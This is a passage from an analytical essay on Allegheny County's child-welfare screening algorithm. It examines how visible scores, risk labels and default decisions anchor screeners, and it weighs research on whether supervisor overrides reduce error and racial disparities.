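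The contrast is probably due mainly to the quality of the advice. The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so a doctor who anchored on it usually anchored on a good answer. In the Spanish experiment, the advice that mattered was deliberately wrong. The AFST is less reliable than the medical system and has no access to most of what the caller said. Its errors can also go unnoticed for longer than a wrong diagnosis might, because a family that the county leaves alone may not appear again for years. Allegheny is therefore closer to the situation in which judging first helps.

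Having screeners judge before they see the score may still leave a good deal of error. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography experiment in which investigators secretly shifted 30% of an AI system's ratings by one category. Human-AI Coevolution, a website that lists research, summarizes what appears to be the same experiment. On the altered cases, automation bias occurred in 36.1% when the advice came first, and 33.9% of readings showed an unjustified change towards the advice when it came second. These figures are secondhand and the two rates may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that a person can make a correct judgment and then abandon it, even if the first judgment is locked so that the change is on record.

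### The anchor in each arrangement

A visible number gives staff a precise value to start from. A screener who sees a 14 may look for reasons why the family is a little better or worse than a 14, when she should be asking whether the allegation is credible. But a number avoids separating two nearly identical families into different categories. The Allegheny data offer evidence that the number's influence is limited, but they don't isolate its effect, because Version 1 also displayed a category and the thermometer.

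With coloured bands, screeners anchor on the colour. If red starts at 15, a 14 and a 15 look very different, while a 15 and a 20 look the same. Red also suggests immediate danger, although the score concerns placement over two years. An Allegheny staff member told the evaluators that many people were used to "risk" meaning imminent serious harm. Bands do remove the temptation to read meaning into a one-point difference. The thermometer survey only recorded what people liked. To find out whether the boundaries change decisions, an agency could compare referrals that score just below a boundary with those that score just above it.

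Allegheny's current protocols go further and replace the number with a label. A screener who sees "High-risk protocol" can't anchor on 18 as opposed to 20, but she still sees the family classified as high-risk. "Low-risk protocol" may be the more dangerous label if she takes it to mean that there is nothing left to find. The evidence here is indirect. In Cheng and Chouldechova's data, once a referral had the mandatory alert, the exact number no longer had a statistically significant association with the decision. The number may still have influenced screeners, because the estimated association was 2.3 percentage points per step, larger than the 0.9 below the cutoff. That estimate was very uncertain, since it rested on 1,494 referrals and three possible scores. Those screeners also saw the alert and the number together, so the effect of a label on its own can only be inferred.

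When a tool sets a default and a supervisor must sign off, the anchor is the decision the software has already entered. Staff no longer have to translate a score into an action, and the supervisor starts from "screen in" and looks for a reason to change it. The sharp fall in screen-outs at a score of 18 is the best evidence that this arrangement changes decisions, and the 57% screen-in rate for mistaken alerts also suggests that it does. Neither result shows whether the cause is anchoring, the effort of an override or the pressure that some screeners felt to comply. An agency could separate anchoring from these other causes by showing the same label to everyone and randomly leaving the decision field blank for some referrals. The sign-off could reduce anchoring, since research in other fields has found less automation bias among people who must answer for their decisions. But a supervisor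 who sees the label before forming a view may anchor on it too.

Hiding the score from investigators keeps them from anchoring on it during the visit and guards against the confirmation bias it could cause. They can still anchor on the screening decision, because they know that someone thought the family needed a visit. The score could also influence them indirectly, because they receive the information that screeners collect. A screener who has seen a 19 may describe the father's jail terms more prominently in her recommendation than she would have after seeing a 9. No one has measured this in Allegheny, but the fault would let researchers test it by comparing what screeners wrote about families with the same assessed score and different shown scores.

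## Do human overrides make screening decisions better?

A supervisor who closes a high-scoring referral may never learn whether she was right. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that before the AFST, Allegheny's screeners heard nothing about how families fared after their decisions, except in rare cases when a child died or nearly died. Researchers can look up how families fared, but the screening decision affects those outcomes.

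### The outcome that nobody sees

If nobody visits a family, nobody takes its case to court, so removal is very unlikely unless another caller starts the process again. Suppose the supervisor overrides the alert on the teacher's referral about the hungry eight-year-old, and two years later the girl is still at home. The county's records would look the same whether the supervisor had correctly seen that the family was coping or the girl had gone hungry for two years without anyone checking.

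An agency can learn much more about overrides that add a visit than about those that cancel one. When a supervisor sends an investigator to a family that the low-risk protocol would have left alone, the investigator finds out what is going on in the home.

If the county investigated 100 referrals with the high-risk alert, about 22 would lead to placement, based on the rate of about 22% in the developers' historical data. In the first year, staff did not screen in 37% of referrals with the alert. If supervisors overrode the same share and chose the referrals at random, they would close about 8 of the 22 (0.37 × 22 ≈ 8). The other rows are invented to show better and worse choices.

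| How supervisors choose the 37 | Placements among the 63 they investigate | Referrals they close that would have led to placement |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14 (22%) | 8 (22%) |
| Better than random | 19 (30%) | 3 (8%) |
| Worse than random | 10 (16%) | 12 (32%) |

The override rate is 37% in every row, so the county can't use it to judge whether the overrides were good. The county can observe the middle column but not the last one. Subtracting the observed placements from 22 doesn't reliably give the last column, because the 22 is an assumption based on past referrals, and staff had closed a quarter of those too.

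Suppose the county finds 14 placements among the 63 families it investigated. It can't tell from its records how many of the families that supervisors closed should also have worried them, so it can't tell whether they chose well. If there were three such families, the supervisors chose well. If there were eight, they did no better than chance, and if there were twelve, they chose badly.

About 5% of the children in Allegheny's closed referrals later entered placement, but that count leaves out every child whom nobody reported again. Placement is also an imperfect measure of whether a visit was needed. An investigator who gets a mother into treatment may prevent a placement, and the referral then looks like a false alarm that the supervisor should have closed.

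### Workers against the algorithm alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions Allegheny's staff made with those the AFST would have made alone. The county has never let the tool decide alone, so the researchers assumed it would screen in every referral scoring 15 or more, the range that the first version labelled "high", and screen out the rest. They applied this rule to referrals from August 2016 to May 2018 on which staff had a choice.

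The algorithm alone would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

In April 2022, just before the paper's presentation, the county recommended a different dataset and different rules for leaving out referrals. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats all the analyses with these changes and reports that the main result held.

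| Who decides (corrected data) | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The algorithm alone, cutoff of 15 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

In the corrected data, the imaginary hotline investigates considerably more families than the real one did, which may inflate its gap between Black and white children. A stricter cutoff that screened in only the children with the mandatory alert would still have left a gap of nearly 12 percentage points, with 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children screened in.

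It is tempting to conclude that the workers spotted the cases in which the algorithm was unfair to Black families. The figures in the original paper point to a duller explanation. The table below divides the children by what the algorithm would have done and gives the share that workers screened in. (The percentages follow from the paper's totals. Its text overstates how many white children the workers added, giving 29.5% of all white children where the totals require 19.5%.)

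| What the algorithm would have done | Black children whom workers screened in | White children whom workers screened in |
|---|---|---|
| Screen in | 69% | 65% |
| Screen out | 45% | 40% |

Workers were more likely to investigate a Black child than a white one both above and below the cutoff. The overall racial gap in their decisions was still smaller than the algorithm's because they closed about a third of the high-scoring referrals. Those closures spared more Black families an investigation only because far more Black children than white children had high scores.

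If the workers had disagreed with the algorithm at random, but as often in each direction as they actually did, they would have screened in about 60% of Black children and 55% of white children. That gap of 5 points is even narrower than the 9-point gap their actual decisions produced. Following a score loosely narrows the gap even when the disagreements are random, so the reduction to 9 points is not evidence that the workers chose their disagreements well.

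Black children within each group may have had higher scores than white children, which would explain some of the difference. Also, only about a third of the closures of high-scoring referrals overrode a default. The rest had high scores with no default attached. Cheng and colleagues count overrides for 21% of the children with the mandatory alert, a lower rate than the county's referral figures imply. At that rate, choosing at random would close about 5 of the 22 referrals in the example above, not 8.

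### What the workers said they were doing

In July 2021 the researchers visited the hotline, watched nine screeners and four supervisors at work, and interviewed them. The staff said they judged each referral as a whole and treated the score as one more piece of information.

One screener was reviewing a referral for a family that a judge had asked the county to look into. The family had several earlier referrals and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The screener predicted a high score, and the tool produced a 20. But the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in an investigation and wanted to close the referral. This is about as strong as the case for an override gets, because the child's current custody status outweighed the family's long history.

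In other cases, screeners were more inclined to investigate than the tool's result suggested. A mother had allegedly stopped giving her daughter prescribed mental health medicine, and the software applied the low-risk protocol. The screener intended to override it because the allegation was serious and an earlier report had described the same thing. Another screener recommended investigating a mother of four despite a score of 11. The caller alleged drug use and neglect, some of the children were young, one had recently been truant, and some had serious dental problems. The screener would have closed the referral if there had been only one or two of these concerns.

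Six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high when they had a lot of contact with public agencies, and too low when they had little. For example, if a parent with private insurance sees a private therapist, the county has no record of it. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the same research, quotes one worker who dismissed old records altogether, saying that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

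Four screeners and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on race, but five screeners said they considered a family's race to allow for bias in who gets reported. One of the five was handling a referral about a fifteen-year-old white boy who needed nine root canals. His dentist had known about the problem for years, and the screener believed the dentist had not reported it because the boy was white.

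These accounts show that staff use facts the model lacks, but they are weaker evidence about why the racial gap was smaller. The researchers showed workers the figures before asking about them, which encourages people to find reasons after the fact. The interviews also took place at least three years after the decisions, when the county was using a different version of the tool. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome", which fits the arithmetic better than the more flattering explanations.

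### The accuracy result that reversed

Cheng and colleagues also measured accuracy, counting a decision to screen in as correct if the child entered placement within two years or someone made a new report within two months. A decision to screen out counted as correct if neither happened. In the original analysis, the algorithm alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the algorithm was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data support a clear conclusion about which is more accurate.

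That seems right, and the measure is part of the problem. Most referred children probably have neither outcome, so the measure counts most investigations as mistakes. A hotline that closed every referral would probably have scored better on it than both the workers and the algorithm. This may also explain the reversal, because the workers' screen-in rate was about 11 percentage points lower in the corrected data than in the original, while the algorithm's hardly changed. Fewer of the workers' decisions therefore counted as needless visits.

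The missing outcome also distorts the comparison. Suppose the algorithm would have screened in a child whom an investigator would have removed, but a worker closed the referral and nobody called again. The measure counts this as a success for the worker and an error for the algorithm. New reports may bias the comparison in the algorithm's favor instead, because Cheng and colleagues assume that a closed referral is more likely than an investigated one to lead to another call. The researchers acknowledge these problems.

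The workers also had a different aim from the model, which predicts placement over two years. They asked whether there was food in the fridge and whether the adults were sober. Four screeners and one supervisor doubted that placement was a good stand-in for abuse or neglect, and one said that most placements in these cases come from conflict between parents and children. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the comparison may judge workers against a goal they aren't pursuing. This is a fair objection to using placement as the only test, but it also makes the workers' judgment hard to fault unless someone measures outcomes they do care about, such as injuries.

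### Workers before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues asked whether the tool changed what people did. Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract to the county. They still work with the county on other projects and disclose interests in a data analytics company. These ties are a reason to look closely at their choices, though the paper was peer reviewed and describes its methods in detail.

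They used 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They counted a referral as Black if it listed at least one Black child, and as white if it listed a white child and no Black children. Their basic equation was:

screened in = β₀ × Black + β₁ × After + β₂ × (Black × After) + controls

Here β₀ is the racial gap before the tool, β₁ is the change for white families, and β₂ is the change in the gap. The controls include the allegation, who made the report, and the number and ages of the children. For referrals since 2013, the researchers also recalculated every score with a later version of the model so they could compare families with the same score.

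Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black referral than a white one. The gap fell by 3.3 points afterwards. Among referrals with the same score and similar characteristics, the gap was 6.4 points and fell by 3.1, or nearly half. The gap fell most among referrals scoring 18 to 20, where it was 9.2 points and fell by 6.0.

The gap in removals also narrowed. Before the tool, a child on a Black referral was 3.7 percentage points more likely to be out of the home within three months, and this difference fell by 1.9 points. As a check, the researchers compared GPS referrals with abuse referrals, which the score can't affect because the county must always investigate them. This comparison gave a similar drop of 1.7 points, but it was significant only at the 10% level.

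Rittenhouse and colleagues also tried to measure mistakes. They counted a referral as a "false negative" if staff closed it and a removal followed within six months. They defined "false positive" in two ways, both shown in the table. All figures are shares of GPS referrals.

| Outcome | White, before and after | Black, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with a removal within six months | 1.50% to 1.17% | 3.02% to 2.70% |
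| Investigated, with no removal within six months | 37.0% to 35.6% | 42.8% to 41.2% |
| Investigated, with no substantiated allegation | 21.7% to 17.8% | 24.8% to 20.2% |

Every rate fell, and the researchers conclude that the tool probably made both groups better off. They stress that false negatives fell by 22% for white referrals and 11% for Black ones. In absolute terms, both fell by almost the same amount, about three in every thousand referrals.

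False negatives fell because staff closed fewer high-scoring referrals, which left fewer closed referrals that a removal could follow. The default should have this effect. But the count still misses children whom nobody reported again. The researchers also had no comparison group for this count, because staff never close the abuse referrals that the researchers used as a check elsewhere.

In the high-scoring group, this came with more investigations that did not lead to removal. But if an investigation is counted as needless when it does not substantiate an allegation, needless investigations fell even in this group. We can't tell from these data whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

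### Why both results can hold

Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the algorithm alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with workers who had no tool. The decisions of workers using the tool can have a smaller gap than those of either the algorithm alone or workers without it.

An algorithm with a large racial gap could still reduce the gap among the people using it, because racial gaps in screening arise in two ways. More Black families have high scores, and staff may treat a Black family and a white family with the same score differently. A default that sends every family with a score of 19 to investigation keeps the first gap but shrinks the second. When workers sometimes ignore the score, the first gap shrinks, but they can still treat Black and white families with the same score differently.

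About three points of the second gap remained among the high-scoring referrals. Because closing a flagged referral requires an override, supervisors were probably overriding the alert somewhat more often for white families. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that workers closed 35% of high-scoring referrals for white children and 31% of those for Black children.

The studies conflict on how much the overall gap changed. In the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues, it barely fell, from 7.8 points to 7.1. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a fall from 10.9 to about 7.6, but they counted referrals rather than children and started their "before" period in 2010 rather than 2015, so the figures need not match. Their year-by-year results show the overall gap falling sharply at the launch and then widening again, though not fully, while the drop among high-scoring referrals lasted, so the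 high-score result deserves more confidence than the overall one.

Evidence from elsewhere is broadly consistent with this. In Colorado, where teams had no default to override, Grimon and Mills found that access to the score reduced racial gaps among low-risk children rather than high-risk ones. Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* examined more than a million investigations in 121 counties. After counties adopted predictive tools, confirmed maltreatment findings fell for Black and Hispanic children and rose for high-risk children. Confirmation comes well after screening, so this is only indirect evidence about hotline decisions.

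### A package that arrived all at once

Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford carried out the county's impact evaluation, published in 2019. They used an interrupted time series, which checks whether an outcome's level or trend changes when a policy begins, and followed decisions for 17 months after the launch. As Cheng and colleagues summarise the results, accuracy rose for children whom staff screened in and may have fallen slightly for those screened out. The racial gap in screening narrowed, but the gap in accuracy may have widened. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that the gain in accuracy was clearest for white children and that the evaluation had limited power to detect effects.

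The possible decline among the children whom staff screened out would matter most for overrides, because wrong overrides end up in that group. The missing outcome is also the biggest problem in that group, so a small change there is hard to interpret.

All of these before-and-after comparisons measure the combined effect of several changes. In August 2016 Allegheny introduced a visible score, a default decision for scores above a cutoff and a rule that only supervisors could override that default. Screeners also began rating risk and safety at about the same time. Any of these changes could explain any improvement in decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the high-risk default with much of the change because the effect was largest where the default applied. That inference is reasonable, but the families subject to the default also had the highest visible scores, which could have influenced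 staff without any rule.

Their data also cover the current rules only briefly. About 28 of the 38 months after the launch fell under the original "mandatory screen-in". The study ended just before the county widened the low-risk protocol, so it can't show what happens when the software closes many more referrals by default.

*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) comes closer to isolating the cutoff's effect by comparing children just above the score at which investigation becomes the default with children just below it. Their families should be nearly alike, except that those above the cutoff are more likely to be investigated. Over the next two months, the children just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive health care, and their parents were more likely to go to jail. The researchers attribute the health gains to the investigation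 itself rather than to removing children from their homes.

This is good evidence for the default, but it reveals little about the overrides. The comparison measures the effect on families who got a visit only because of the default. When a supervisor overrode an alert, the family got no visit, and probably would not have had one with a slightly lower score either. So the study can't show what a visit would have done for these families.

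### Correction or inconsistency?

Overrides may correct the model's errors, because screeners have information that the model doesn't, such as that a child is already in custody or that a grandmother has moved in. The strongest evidence for this is that, during the software fault, staff screened in families more often when the score on the screen was wrongly low, which random disagreement would not explain.

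Overrides may instead bring back the inconsistency that the tool was supposed to reduce, since override rates differed from one supervisor to the next. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the racial gap for each of 29 screeners who worked both before and after the launch. Several had large gaps before the launch, and the gaps varied much less between screeners afterwards. If the screeners became more alike because they followed the score more closely, each override could undo a little of that consistency.

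That result needs some caution because the researchers included anyone with at least 20 referrals in each period, and a gap based on only 20 referrals is mostly noise. The county's own, much smaller test had found no improvement in consistency.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated how differently staff treated Black and white children who had the same potential for future maltreatment. They used placement within six months, if the child stayed at home, as a stand-in for that potential, but nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child whom the county investigated. If referrals were randomly assigned to supervisors, lenient and strict supervisors would face similar families, and researchers could see whether the lenient supervisors' extra closures led to more harm. Allegheny does not appear to assign referrals to screeners this way, so the researchers could only give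 ranges. The unexplained gap was between 8.8 and 10.4 points before the tool was introduced and between 6.2 and 7.2 points after. Staff discretion therefore still seems to allow some unequal treatment, though less than before.

Both readings can apply to the same supervisor's overrides. She has a good case for correcting a score when she can name a recent fact that the model could not have used, and a much weaker one when she simply thinks the score gives too much weight to a family's past. The model's weights already reflect how strongly such histories predicted placement in earlier cases. If she lowers a score because of an old prison term, that term may have hardly affected the score, and staff who don't know what goes into the model cannot tell.
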